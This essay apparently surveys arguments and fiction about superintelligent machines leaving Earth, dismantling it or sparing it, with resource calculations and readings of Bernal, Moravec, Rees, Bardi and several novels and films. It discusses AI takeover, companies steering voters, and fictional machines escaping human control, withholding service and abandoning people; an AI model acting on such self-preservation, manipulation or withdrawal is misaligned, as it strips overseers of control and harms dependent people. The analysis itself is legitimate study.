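# Superintelligent machines that leave Earth or take it apart: the arguments and the fiction

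## What the scenarios are and how large the solar system's resources are

A superintelligence is a machine, or a group of machines, that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. None exists yet, but novelists, philosophers and AI researchers have considered at length what would happen to Earth if one did. Many of them imagine it leaving for the asteroids, other planets or an orbit close to the Sun. Some expect people to keep Earth for themselves, and some expect it to become a nature reserve. Others expect the planet to be left dead or taken apart.

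The idea that machines may supplant people goes back at least to 1863, when the future novelist Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, that people were building their own successors. He expected the machines to stay on Earth and treat people kindly, because they could not reproduce without human help, whereas most later scenarios assume that they can.

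### Four outcomes

In *departure*, the machines move their activity off Earth and stop dealing with people. In *dismantling*, they deliberately use Earth, its living things or other planets as material or fuel. In *incidental destruction*, people or other living things die as a side effect of what the machines do, for instance because their industry heats the planet or their equipment in space blocks the sunlight. In *preservation*, the machines choose to keep Earth and its biosphere (living things and the conditions that keep them alive), for their own reasons or for ours.

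Writers often conflate these scenarios, partly because they can overlap. Machines could take Mercury apart and preserve Earth. They could also leave Earth without ill will and then build so much around the Sun that Earth froze, which would combine departure with incidental destruction. Accidental freezing and deliberate dismantling would both kill the people on Earth, but different things would prevent them. A machine with no use for Earth would need only a reason to take some care, while one that wanted Earth's material would need a reason strong enough to outweigh the material's value.

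All four outcomes also leave open how the machines got into a position to choose. Much of the worry about AI is about a takeover, in which misaligned AIs (AIs whose goals conflict with what their makers intended) seize effectively all power from people. But people might also hand over power, or themselves order machines to mine a planet.

### Going into space without giving up Earth

A superintelligence can send a copy of itself to the asteroid belt and keep running in its data centres on Earth.

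So departure involves both expanding into space and withdrawing from Earth, and an argument for expansion does not by itself support withdrawal. If space offers more energy and room, that is a reason to build there, but not a reason to switch off a power station in Texas that already works. To conclude that the machines will leave us alone, one needs a further premise, either that they would lose more than they gain by staying or that they have some wish to let people be. The machines might also split up, and people would then still have to live with the ones that stayed.

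Withdrawal does not guarantee safety either. A machine with no presence on Earth can still stand between Earth and the Sun.

### The quantities

How much the machines stand to gain in space, and how much they would give up by sparing Earth, depends on a few numbers. The Sun's output comes from the International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015). The masses of the Sun and planets come from *Numbers about the solar system III*, a table published by IMCCE, the French institute that computes planetary positions. *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt* (Pitjeva and Pitjev, 2018) calculates the mass of the whole asteroid belt from its slight pull on planets and spacecraft, using more than 800,000 observations. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* reports a world energy supply of just over 600 exajoules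 in 2025, which averages 19 trillion watts over the 31.5 million seconds in a year.

| Quantity | Value | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 20 trillion times human use |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 9,000 times human use |
| Human energy use, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ W | |
| Mass of the Sun | 2.0 × 10³⁰ kg | 333,000 Earths |
| Mass of Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | |
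| Mass of Venus | 4.9 × 10²⁴ kg | 0.8 Earths |
| Mass of Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | 0.055 Earths |
| Mass of the main asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ kg | 0.0004 Earths |

Earth's share of the sunlight follows from geometry. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light has travelled a distance *d* it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks as much of that light as a flat disc of area π*R*² would (the area of its shadow, which is a quarter of its surface). Its share is the disc divided by the sphere:

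π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)²

With *R* = 6.378 × 10⁶ m and *d* = 1.496 × 10¹¹ m, *R*/2*d* is 2.13 × 10⁻⁵. Its square, the fraction of the Sun's output that Earth intercepts, is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Multiplying this fraction by the Sun's output gives the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W in the table. Multiplying the measured strength of sunlight at Earth's distance, 1,361 watts per square metre, by the area of Earth's disc gives the same figure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the same fraction in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* to argue that indifferent machines would not give up even that much.

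Matter is distributed quite differently from sunlight. Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars have a combined mass of 11.8 × 10²⁴ kg, and Earth makes up half of it. The asteroid belt, which many stories treat as an inexhaustible mine, has only 1/2,500 of Earth's mass. There is far more material further out, and Jupiter alone has the mass of 318 Earths, but most of it is hydrogen and helium. The Sun holds more than 99.8% of the solar system's known mass, according to HyperPhysics' *Sun*, a page in a physics reference work. The claim that the solar system is so big that Earth doesn't matter to anyone with access to the rest is therefore a good description of its energy, but a poor one of the rock within easy reach of the Sun.

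### Dyson swarms

To get much more power than Earth receives, a machine would have to collect it in space. The usual design is a Dyson swarm, in which a very large number of collectors orbit a star and together capture most of its light. The idea first appeared in Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*, according to *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021), and the physicist Freeman Dyson made it famous in the 1960s. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, reports that Dyson knew a solid sphere would be very unstable and told his early critics in the journal *Science* that he was thinking of separate collectors in orbit. He had written of a "spherical shell", however, and people have pictured a solid ball around the Sun ever since.

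How much material would a swarm take? *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) follows Dyson in putting a complete one around a star like the Sun at roughly the mass of Jupiter. Spread evenly over a sphere at Earth's distance, that much matter comes to almost seven tonnes per square metre, which is a thick wall. Collectors that only have to catch light could be much thinner. Mercury's mass, spread over the same sphere, gives 1.2 kilograms per square metre. The asteroid belt gives 8.5 grams, about a tenth of the weight of office paper, and a swarm closer to the Sun would have a smaller sphere to cover. So whether a full swarm requires anyone to take a planet apart depends on how light the collectors can be, and nobody knows that yet. (These figures also assume that every kilogram is usable, which is generous.)

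A swarm can also be partial. The 2021 paper on viability proposes 5.5 billion satellites around Mars to match humanity's power consumption in 2019, 18 trillion watts. Its abstract also puts the swarm's power at between 0.74 and 2.77% of the Sun's total output. Even the lower figure is more than a hundred billion times that consumption, so the paper's numbers need some caution. Still, the first target suggests that replacing all the energy people use would take only a tiny fraction of a full swarm.

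Swarms need looking after. *Dust to Dust* (2026), an analysis of what alien technology might leave behind, finds that the elements of an unguided swarm collide as soon as their orbits become even partly random, and that a swarm dense enough to catch most of the star's light would destroy itself almost at once. But *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) finds arrangements in which large reflecting discs keep their positions without active control, and it suggests stacking the orbits in parallel planes so that they do not cross. Either way, machines that built a swarm and then left it unattended would risk losing it, so a swarm is an odd project for machines that mean to leave the solar system.

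All computing and industry produce waste heat that they must get rid of. A swarm that absorbs sunlight has to release the energy again as infrared radiation, which astronomers look for. *The Search for Technosignatures* mentions seven small red stars with more infrared than expected. Partly built swarms are one possible explanation, but the evidence is well short of a detection.

### Self-replicating machines and doubling

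Nobody could launch a swarm from Earth piece by piece, so the proposals rely on self-replicating machines or factories, which build copies of themselves from local material and energy. The copies build copies too, which doubles their number at regular intervals.

If a 100-tonne factory could build a copy of itself in a year, and each copy did the same, there would be 1,024 factories after ten years and about a million after twenty. If nothing slowed them, they would outweigh the asteroid belt after 55 years. Mercury is 138 times heavier than the belt, but the factories would outweigh it only seven years later, in year 62, and Earth in year 66.

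The machines would slow down as the easy ore ran out, hauls got longer and heat built up. The timescale also depends on the doubling period. If each copy took ten years, the 66 years would become 660. Still, the example shows why a large stock of material elsewhere protects Earth for less time than one might think. If the machines keep doubling, each doubling uses about as much material as all the earlier ones combined, so a stock a hundred times larger lasts fewer than seven more doublings. Whether they would keep doubling depends on their goals, which this calculation doesn't address.

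Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, works out a version in which people stay in charge. His factory would stand on the Moon, Mercury, Mars or an asteroid. It would consist of a power station, a system that gathers ores and turns them into metals, plastic and propellant, a system that shapes and assembles parts, and space transport. After about 50 doublings, he expects a civilisation of 10¹⁶ people with 10¹⁹ tons of structure and machinery and 3 × 10²⁴ W of electric power, which implies a first factory of around 9,000 tons. The final structure would weigh about four times as much as the asteroid belt but only 3% as much as Mercury, and its power would be under 1% of the Sun's output. So on Shubov's figures, machine-run industry could expand rapidly and enormously across the solar system without using Earth's rock, but seven more doublings of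 its power would take about all of the Sun's output.

Humanity's energy supply also grows exponentially, but more slowly. The Energy Institute reports that world energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025. At that rate, it would take about 540 years to equal all the sunlight that Earth intercepts, and about 1,800 years to equal the Sun's entire output.

### What a story can show

Much of the thinking about these outcomes has come from fiction, which Yudkowsky argued is mostly a poor guide to the future in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. A forecaster can spread belief over many possibilities or admit ignorance, but a novelist has to pick one line of events and fill it with detail. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but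 less likely to come true as told. Ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, have about an 11% chance of all being right. Writers also choose events that entertain. Yudkowsky cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct with no successor.

Few people take fiction as prophecy, but some make the subtler mistake of treating it as precedent, as Yudkowsky caught himself doing. Someone had suggested that advanced brain implants would not raise intelligence much, citing a traveller in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has such implants but does not seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the traveller had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that he was arguing about the condition of a fictional character.

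He also claims that the worst effect of other people's stories is that they stop readers from imagining anything for themselves. That seems too strong. By his own account, the hardest part of a large question is finding the possibilities that deserve attention. A story can help with that by supplying a motive nobody had considered, or by following a familiar plan to a consequence its advocates had missed. Stapledon, for example, described the Dyson swarm in a novel more than twenty years before a physicist did. The novel gave no reason to think anyone had built one, and to find such evidence astronomers have to look for the heat a swarm would give off.

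## The view that machines will move into space and leave Earth to people

The physicist J. D. Bernal gave an early version of this view in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), though his version begins with people rather than machines. He predicted that some people would replace most of their bodies with machinery and move into space, while the rest stayed as they were and kept Earth. He meant the prediction seriously, and gave the scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance of occurring".

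One reason Bernal gave for going was energy. Even if people used all the sunlight that reaches Earth, he wrote, they would still waste all but one two-billionth of the Sun's output (the figure is nearly right). He proposed hollow globes about ten miles across, made mostly from asteroids or the rings of Saturn, with perhaps twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants each. The other reason was that people who had got rid of most of their bodies would need little oxygen or food, so space would suit them better than a planet. Bernal thought they would eventually find it an advantage to contain no organic material at all, and would become small groups of mental units linked by radio, with sense organs a great distance away. Earth would no longer have to grow so much food, and could "revert to a very much more natural state" for anyone who still cared about nature.

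The emigrants would be scientists, technicians and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population. Bernal saw two obstacles. Science needs recruits and workers from outside, which stops scientists from becoming a closed caste, and scientists feel part of humanity and would be shocked at the idea of abandoning it. He expected both to weaken with time. The majority, well fed and at peace, might be content to let these "fanatical but useful people" carry on, and by the time they noticed how much had changed, it would be too late to interfere.

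Bernal argued that if both kinds stayed on one planet, there might not be room for them, and the better organised kind would reduce the numbers of the other until it was no longer a serious inconvenience. Space, he wrote, may offer "a very convenient solution". The better organised kind could leave, and the old mankind would remain "in undisputed possession of the earth". This peaceful split doesn't depend on kindness, because in Bernal's account the danger comes from crowding, which emigration would end.

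In his next sentence, however, Bernal says Earth may become "a human zoo", run so cleverly that the people in it don't know they are there for observation and experiment. People would then hardly have undisputed possession of Earth, and the emigrants wouldn't really have left, since they would still be managing people. Crowding would also return. Bernal expected the globes to multiply and compete for sunlight and asteroid material until the pressure drove some adventurous colony out towards the stars. The same pressure might equally drive another colony back to Earth.

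### Moravec's companies and emigrants

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected most of the emigrants to be machines that left for commercial reasons. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) predicted that robots would reason as well as people between 2030 and 2040, and that companies would have no human staff by the middle of the century. These companies would then run short of customers, because robots don't buy goods and people without wages would run out of money. Moravec proposed taxing the companies to pay everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. People would decide the taxes, because companies can own property and make contracts but can't vote.

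The same arrangement pushes the companies off the planet. Ordinary goods become too cheap to earn much, so a company has to keep inventing new ones to win customers and pay its taxes, and that takes research on an enormous scale. But large, dangerous plants on Earth attract high taxes. In space a company can use huge structures and energies cheaply, and it can keep dangerous organisms or molecular machines well away from everybody. It doesn't have to launch a whole laboratory. It sends a small "seed" colony to an asteroid or a little moon, where the seed uses local material and energy to grow to almost any size. The finished facility sends product designs to its parent company and gets back news of what customers want. (Earth's own Moon might be out of bounds, Moravec thought, especially to anyone who would change how it looks.)

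One improvement on Bernal's argument is that this one doesn't have to assume that machines like space or want to be rid of people. The companies leave because people have made Earth expensive, and they keep in touch because their customers live there. So they haven't fully departed, and they have a reason to look after people for as long as they depend on them as customers.

Moravec also worried about people turning themselves into machines, because people have no built-in laws to restrain them. A ban would drive the most eager underground, with "potential for very ugly confrontations" when the authorities found them. Without a ban, converted people might damage the planet, on purpose or by accident. His compromise lets people on Earth improve their health, appearance, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human bounds. Anyone who wants more must give up legal standing as a human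 being, including police protection, a pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they get complete freedom and a severance payment big enough for "a comfortable space homestead". The electorate might also let an emigrant leave behind one copy whose mind has been altered to prefer staying.

Moravec calls the emigrants Exes. Some are ex-humans, and others are ex-companies, the space divisions of firms that have failed on Earth. They redesign themselves, trade inventions, merge, split and sometimes absorb one another. Moravec wrote that "the garden of earthly delights will be reserved for the meek," and in his account Earth stays quiet while the Exes compete and change in space.

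### Where the built-in laws run out

To stop the companies from ignoring their tax bills, Moravec proposes building the law into their minds. One part of a company's mind would plan and simulate, and a much simpler part would rate the possible outcomes as good or bad. The simpler part would contain the law, perhaps the whole of company law with human rights and antitrust rules, so that the company had no desire to cheat. He compares this to the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. He admits that companies may find "creative interpretations of the laws" and expects a period of tuning to deal with them. Further clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against an outlaw, by refusing it services or by force, and make any company that grew too big split up. The same clauses could extend to defending Earth against threats from elsewhere in the solar system.

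Moravec assumes that designers can choose what a machine wants. He expected few qualms about keeping superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", because a robot's designers can build it to enjoy the role. But an AI could be misaligned if its designers can't choose what it wants, or if they try and get it slightly wrong.

Even if the installation works, the scheme depends on voters who can make up their own minds. Moravec expects companies to build detailed models of human psychology and steer their customers, who are also the voters, "like adults redirecting toddlers". A company with no desire to break the tax law might still shift opinion about what that law should be in the ordinary course of selling things, and it's hard to see which clause that would violate. Communities would also have to compete for companies, and would lose them if they taxed too heavily. In Dike Blair's *Interview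 with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec conceded that "a little bit of human collusion" would be necessary and suggested international rules.

The biggest weakness is in space, as Moravec himself points out. Ex-companies will rarely meet a situation to which their built-in laws apply, and the laws will "diminish in significance" as the Exes rewrite themselves with no voters to direct them. Ex-humans are free of mandatory law from the start. The space frontier also develops faster than Earth's economy, and an Ex that falls behind its neighbours is likely to become food for them. Moravec says this may be the routine fate of people who stay on Earth too long before emigrating. People who never emigrate don't look safe either, if an Ex wants anything on Earth. Their planetary defence would consist of taxed, law-abiding companies that would have to hold off faster ones from space.

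The remaining safeguard is the Exes' character. Moravec expects them to keep a core of principles that they seldom alter, and he asks "why choose to become a psychopath?" He argues that immortal beings that can remember billions of acquaintances do better if others can trust them. That seems right for dealings among Exes. But an Ex that harmed people on Earth would lose its good reputation only if other Exes cared, and people might have little to offer that would make them care. Moravec also expects the principles themselves to evolve by Darwinian selection, so any decency the Exes start with would last only as long as it helped them survive.

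Moravec thought superintelligence had plenty of room, writing that it could grow for a very long time before making "the barest mark on the galaxy". The galaxy is large enough for that, but factories that doubled every year would use up the asteroid belt within decades. The Exes could therefore run short of easily accessible material near the Sun long before most of them had reached another star. Moravec went on to expect that expanding machines would eventually absorb whatever they met, including living worlds.

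His later book *Robot* also describes asteroid mines and a long retirement for people, but gives the retired a lower status. According to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a notice of the book, people own the companies only nominally and may come to resemble pets or animals in a nature preserve. This resembles Bernal's zoo, though presumably without the experiments.

### Minds that need no planet

Martin Rees, a cosmologist and formerly Britain's Astronomer Royal, argues that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of flesh-and-blood brains, and he sees no such limits on electronic computers. He adds in *Why First Contact Could Be With Artificial Life* that fully inorganic minds "won't need an atmosphere" and "may prefer zero-g, especially for constructing massive artifacts". So he expects them to develop their greatest powers in deep space, rather than on Earth or even Mars. In *Why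 Alien Life Will Be Robotic*, an article for the magazine *Nautilus*, he calls Earth's biosphere "far from optimal" for advanced AI.

In a comment for *New Scientist*, Rees said that Earth "would no longer seem an alluring environment" to such minds and that they "would be likely to leave our descendants undisturbed". He called this a reassuring thought. The quotations come from extracts in the news report *Deep space exploration could lead to emergence of new genetically modified humans*.

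How reassuring this view is depends partly on where the minds originate. In *Curtains For Us All?*, Rees expects the post-human era to begin with settlers on Mars, who would redesign themselves with genetic engineering and perhaps link or download themselves into machines. They would have more reason to do so than people on Earth because Mars suits humans so badly, and Rees hopes that people on Earth will restrain the use of these techniques. Minds that arose on Mars would have no holdings on Earth to give up, but a superintelligence that started in data centres on Earth would already have a working base here. Not needing air would be no reason to abandon it.

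Avoiding gravity is also a weak reason for machines to leave Earth. Rees says only that they *may* prefer to do without it, chiefly for building very large things. They could build these in orbit and keep their computers on Earth.

He also doubts that such minds would want to spread. He argues that Darwinian selection favoured aggression along with intelligence, but minds that design their own successors "need not be aggressive or expansionist". Moravec disagrees. His Exes also design themselves, but he writes that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter", because no designer foresees everything and those that choose badly die out. Even if Rees is right about most advanced minds, Earth could still be at risk from the rest. If 99 machine lineages in every hundred have no wish to expand and one keeps expanding, then after enough doublings that one will hold nearly all the equipment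 in the solar system, unless the others are willing and able to stop it.

Rees is less certain than his reassuring remark suggests. He told the Academy of Achievement that he thought it plausible that people would "continue as humans" on Earth while life beyond it redesigned itself, perhaps for billions of years. But he also conjectures about advanced minds elsewhere that "we won't be able to fathom their intentions", and if the same is true of our own machines, we can hardly count on their leaving us alone. In a 2026 interview with Manolis Andriotakis for the Greek newspaper *Kathimerini*, he dismissed Ray Kurzweil's idea of a singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, as pure science fiction. He said that advanced aliens might simply be in deep space thinking deep thoughts, with no interest in conquest. He also thought it possible that electronic robots would eventually replace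 people, and said that we should welcome this if the robots were conscious and could appreciate the universe, though he described his views on the matter as still open.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, puts more weight on resources. He argues that machines will go into space because most resources are far from Earth, and that they will take little interest in people. Most energy and hydrogen is far from Earth, but this is less true of rock near the Sun. His second claim is only partly reassuring, because machines with no interest in people would have no reason to persecute them but also no reason to avoid harming them while doing other things.

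### Bardi's treeline

In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with Anthropic's AI model Claude, Ugo Bardi uses ecology to argue that machines and people will separate. He starts with a 1934 experiment in which the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, into one flask with one food supply. One species died out. The result illustrates what biologists now call the competitive exclusion principle, that two species can't live indefinitely on the same limiting resource.

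Bardi applies the principle to AI by treating AI systems as replicators. Developers copy the models and training methods that work well and drop the others, and AI systems are beginning to produce training data and help judge what works. He argues that this is enough for selection, whether or not the systems want anything. He also assumes that they would beat people in any contest for resources, and he focuses on land. AI systems need electricity, sunlight is the most abundant source of it on Earth, and land that people need for farming could go to solar panels instead. In the extreme case, panels would cover the whole planet and nothing biological would survive.

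But competitors can share a resource if they use it in different places. Trees usually outcompete grass for sunlight by shading it, but they can't live above a certain height on a mountain, so grass grows there without them. Bardi proposes that a similar boundary could separate machines from people. On Earth, solar panels work well in the Sahara, the Atacama and central Australia, where few people have ever lived, and badly in wet tropical forests, under monsoon clouds and at high latitudes. He estimates that 30 to 40% of ice-free land is bad for panels and decent for people. Panels and data centres also need minerals, which are finite, so machines would put their equipment where sunlight is strongest, in deserts and, above all, in space, where he estimates that sunlight is effectively ten to fifteen times as good an energy source.

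The people in Bardi's future are free but not well off. People and machines have mined out the planet, so people recycle the ruins of their old civilisation, get electricity from wind and underground heat, and probably live with less technology. There are fewer of them, which Bardi regards as the continuation of a decline already under way, and they never settle in space. Moravec's retired humanity lives in luxury because the companies pay it taxes, whereas Bardi's machines have no obligations to anyone. He thinks they might still trade with people, and might want organic compounds that living cells make best, which would give them a reason to keep Earth's climate stable.

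His map doesn't quite match his list. He gives machines a foothold in the equatorial regions and people the temperate and polar ones, but much of the wet tropical forest he rates as poor for panels is near the equator, while the great deserts mostly lie outside it. This mismatch is easier to fix than the problem with the treeline itself.

Trees stop at the treeline because they can't live above it, but solar panels still work in a rainforest, though less well, and Bardi concedes that machines could cover such places. Suppose a panel yields ten units of energy in orbit and one in the Sahara. A machine with a single panel should put it in orbit. A machine with more panels than it can launch should put the rest in the Sahara, if one unit is worth more than the cost of making and running a panel there. Once the Sahara is full, the same calculation applies to less sunny places such as France.

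So if space is better, machines would put their first panels there. But they would leave Earth alone only if equipment stayed so scarce that all of it went to space, or if using Earth at all made them worse off. Bardi relies on scarcity, since minerals are finite, though he also describes the Moon, Mars and the asteroids as potentially vast sources of minerals. Metal from an asteroid would probably stay in space, which helps his case. But he says metal from Earth is expensive to lift against gravity, which makes Earth the cheapest place to use it.

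He ends by hoping for mercy from AIs, in a part of the essay that he labels highly speculative. He accepts that Gause's principle of competitive exclusion doesn't determine how two separated species will treat each other. His model is the Hain, an ancient civilisation in Ursula Le Guin's fiction that watches over younger worlds without ruling or mining them, and he thinks AIs will be merciful too. But by his own account, the Hain do almost the opposite of what Gause's principle would predict. He assumes at the start that the AI systems that fill the solar system will be the ones that spread best, so he still needs to explain why merciful ones would spread best.

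## Stories in which the machines go away

Bardi hopes that the machines will be merciful because the people in his future have little else to protect them. Storytellers who send machines away have to decide whether the machines are merciful, since a plot needs a reason for the departure and people still living on Earth afterwards. The machines' reasons for leaving range from kindness to fear, and they have surprisingly little to do with how well the people left behind get by.

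### For people's own good

John W. Campbell published "The Machine" in the magazine *Astounding* in 1935 under the name Don A. Stuart. In the story, a thinking machine has run Earth since the 1950s. By the early 22nd century it provides all the food, keeps the weather warm and has got rid of disease, and most people spend their days playing games. A few hobbyists still grow vegetables in soil or build things from old plans. One of them, Tal Mason, has just finished a propeller aeroplane, which the Machine forbids him to fly. Then every air car, screen and food dispenser in the world stops working, and the Machine announces that it is leaving.

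The Machine had already left one people before it came to Earth. *The computer in science fiction*, by the novelist Michael Kurland, quotes the passage in which it describes its origin on Dwranl, a planet of the star Sirius. The people there built it to be as helpful to their race as possible, and it took over one task after another because it could not stop itself. For nearly 20,900 years it did whatever they demanded, and only in its last 78 years there did it understand that refusing a request might help more than granting it. By then nobody knew how it worked. When it began to refuse, people treated it as a god and sacrificed young women in the hope of starting it up again, so it left them to rebuild their civilisation alone. On Earth it reaches the same conclusion after about a century and a half.

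The sacrifices give the Machine a reason to leave rather than just do less. People who know that a helper is still there and might relent will put their effort into pleading with it, and will plant crops only once it has gone. But this would equally support leaving on a date known in advance, after a generation of farming lessons, whereas the Machine cuts off the food in a day. It says in its farewell speech that the race will survive even if many individuals die, and that plenty of hobbyists know how to grow food.

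Most people, cold and hungry for the first time in their lives, turn savage, and some become cannibals. Mason and a self-educated minority flee north to a city that has stood empty since the 20th century, repair what they find there and fight off raiders from the south. The deaths don't quite fit any of the four outcomes usually used to divide this subject, because people die when the Machine stops providing for them, not from anything it builds or burns.

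The cure doesn't work, either, because within a few generations the northerners' descendants drift south, where food hangs on the trees, and lose the habit of work. They start to worship the memory of the Machine, which they call "Gaht". Campbell's sequel "The Invaders" takes place three thousand years after the departure, in a garden where nobody needs any skill to survive, because the Machine had removed every threat to people, including microbes. *John Campbell's "The Invaders" (short story) & "Rebellion" (novelette)* (2012), a reader's summary, compares these people to the Eloi, the feeble descendants of humanity in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. The Machine had withdrawn its services, but people came to depend on the safe planet it left behind.

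Three-eyed aliens then land, enslave everybody and breed people for strength or intelligence, which Campbell presents for a while as good for them. In the last story, "Rebellion", another three thousand years have passed. A secretly bred line of very intelligent people works out the principles of the Machine's antigravity, builds a force field that the aliens' weapons can't pierce and exiles the aliens to Venus. So people do get their independence back, about six thousand years late, and they owe it more to a eugenics programme than to the Machine's absence. (Campbell liked to provoke his readers.)

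The SF Encyclopedia puts "The Machine" among pulp stories that regard machines with "quasi-supernatural awe". That fits the Machine's powers, though within the story the Machine is trying to cure people of their awe. Other machines in the fiction of the period respond differently to similar instructions. In Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), humanity also dwindles through dependence, but the machines stay to defend it and eventually succeed it. Jack Williamson's robots in *The Humanoids* (1949) have orders "to serve and obey, and to guard men from harm". As Kurland tells it, they obey so thoroughly that a man can't shave or cut up a lamb chop before a robot takes the blade away. An instruction to help people could therefore produce a machine that never leaves them alone, if it protects each person now as Williamson's robots do, or one that abandons them overnight, if it serves the race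 over thousands of years as the Machine does.

### Because people are too slow

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem presented his novel *Golem XIV* (1981) as a scholarly edition from the future. The title page in the 2019 edition names an American university press and the year 2047, and the book includes a foreword from 2027, two lectures by a computer and an afterword by a scientist at MIT. According to Cannonball Read's review *Golem XIV* (2021), the Pentagon has developed a series of supercomputers for warfare, but the last two, GOLEM XIV and HONEST ANNIE, keep developing by themselves and lose interest in war. Annie stops communicating with its makers, while Golem turns to philosophy and lectures to human audiences.

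The first lecture is about humanity, which Golem considers an accidental and rather poor product of evolution. The second is about Golem itself, which claims to have outgrown the greatest human geniuses and says that Annie has outgrown it by at least as much. Golem says that intelligence rises in steps with gaps between them, and that a mind that crosses a gap can no longer make itself understood to those below. Annie's silence would then be a result of growth rather than hostility. Golem later falls silent too, before the editors can get its answers to a set of yes-or-no questions they had hoped to add.

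The *Golem XIV* page on Stanisław Lem's official site describes the machine's "inexplicable departure from the human world". The page also includes a comment by the critic Joseph Francavilla, who describes the book's vision of artificial minds that develop beyond our cosmos. No one on Earth goes hungry because of the departure, but the Pentagon loses two very expensive weapons and some academics lose their most interesting colleague.

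In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), the machine has a similar motive but is more likeable. Theodore Twombly, a lonely man who writes other people's letters for a living, buys an operating system that calls itself Samantha, and they fall in love. Samantha at first worries about having no body, then decides it is an advantage. "I can be anywhere and everywhere simultaneously," she tells Theodore and his friends at a picnic. BPSI's *An Off the Couch Discussion of the Film Her 2013* treats this speech as the moment when her curiosity overtakes her tact. She later admits to talking with thousands of other people and loving hundreds of them. Finally, she tells him all the operating systems are leaving. She compares their life together to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the gaps between the words have become almost endless.

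The explanation is touching, but it doesn't quite account for why Samantha leaves. Boredom would be a problem if she could attend to only one thing at a time, but she can attend to thousands. She could keep up a slow conversation with Theodore using a tiny fraction of her capacity and spend the rest elsewhere. One might reply that a fragment kept back for Theodore wouldn't be Samantha, or that it would soon want to leave too. Moravec foresaw the second difficulty and proposed that an emigrant leave behind a copy altered to prefer staying, but few people would find it romantic to live with a partner altered in that way.

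It is even less clear where the operating systems go. Paula Murphy, of Dublin City University, describes Samantha as moving "to a processing platform beyond matter". Booker Horror's *Her (2013, dir. Spike Jonze)* describes the destination as a higher plane where no human can follow, and notes that the film leaves what happens there to speculation. Theodore and his friend Amy, who has also lost an operating system she was close to, end the film looking at the city from the roof of their building.

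The people left behind in *Her* are sad but in reasonably good shape. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the machines have been kindly preparing people for a world beyond their understanding, and by the end the characters handle their relationships better than before. On that reading, Samantha does what Campbell's Machine should have done and improves people's skills before she goes. The entry also predicts a time when people no longer understand "the systems which keep us alive". *Her* can end gently because those systems are still running and the city still has its lights.

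### To escape, or by agreement

Ian McDonald's *River of Gods* (2004) takes place in 2047, in an India that has split into rival states. Artificial intelligences, which McDonald calls aeais, "populate the techno-tronic framework of society", as a Strange Horizons review puts it, and most are lesser programs that nobody wants to destroy. The law bans the most advanced aeais, and a police agent, Mr. Nandha, hunts down and destroys those that break it. The few third-generation aeais are far more intelligent than people and know that people will kill them if they can. They try to understand humanity, partly through Aj, a young woman with an aeai's presence in her mind. They also secretly back a power company's research into energy from other universes, which gives them a way to escape into one.

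The people who stay lose almost nothing, because the aeais that do the everyday work stay too. A machine runs away from people only if they can hurt it, so escape makes sense at an early stage, before the machine has factories or defences of its own. It would also want to get well out of reach, and another universe is a better refuge than an asteroid, which a civilisation with rockets could get to. We can't tell from the machine's fear what it would do if it ever became strong enough to come back.

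In Peter F. Hamilton's *Pandora's Star* (2004), people and machines separate on friendlier terms. In the 24th century, people travel between hundreds of planets through wormholes. The software built to run the wormhole network has evolved into the Sentient Intelligence, or SI. The two sides have agreed that the SI will have a planet, Vinmar, to itself, and that people will keep simpler programs, without minds of their own, to do the work.

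In Penguin Random House's *Author Q&A*, Hamilton said that nobody can predict how an AI would evolve into something new, so nobody can know whether it would become hostile. He chose to make his "indifferent to us. Almost." Much of the plot depends on the "almost", because the SI recruits a young woman, Mellanie, as its agent among people. Kara.Reviews' *Pandora's Star* likens the SI to the Eschaton, another powerful and neutral machine, from Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky*. The Eschaton, though, removes most people from Earth and scatters them across other planets without asking.

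The Commonwealth, Hamilton's human civilisation, can also spare Vinmar easily because it has wormholes. Hamilton says in the same interview that wormholes exist today only as a mathematical possibility and that he doesn't expect practical ones in the near or even medium future. Without them, the only rocky planets people could offer machines would be Mercury, Venus and Mars, and people would have no way to stop the machines from taking a second one.

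### Because perfect minds always go

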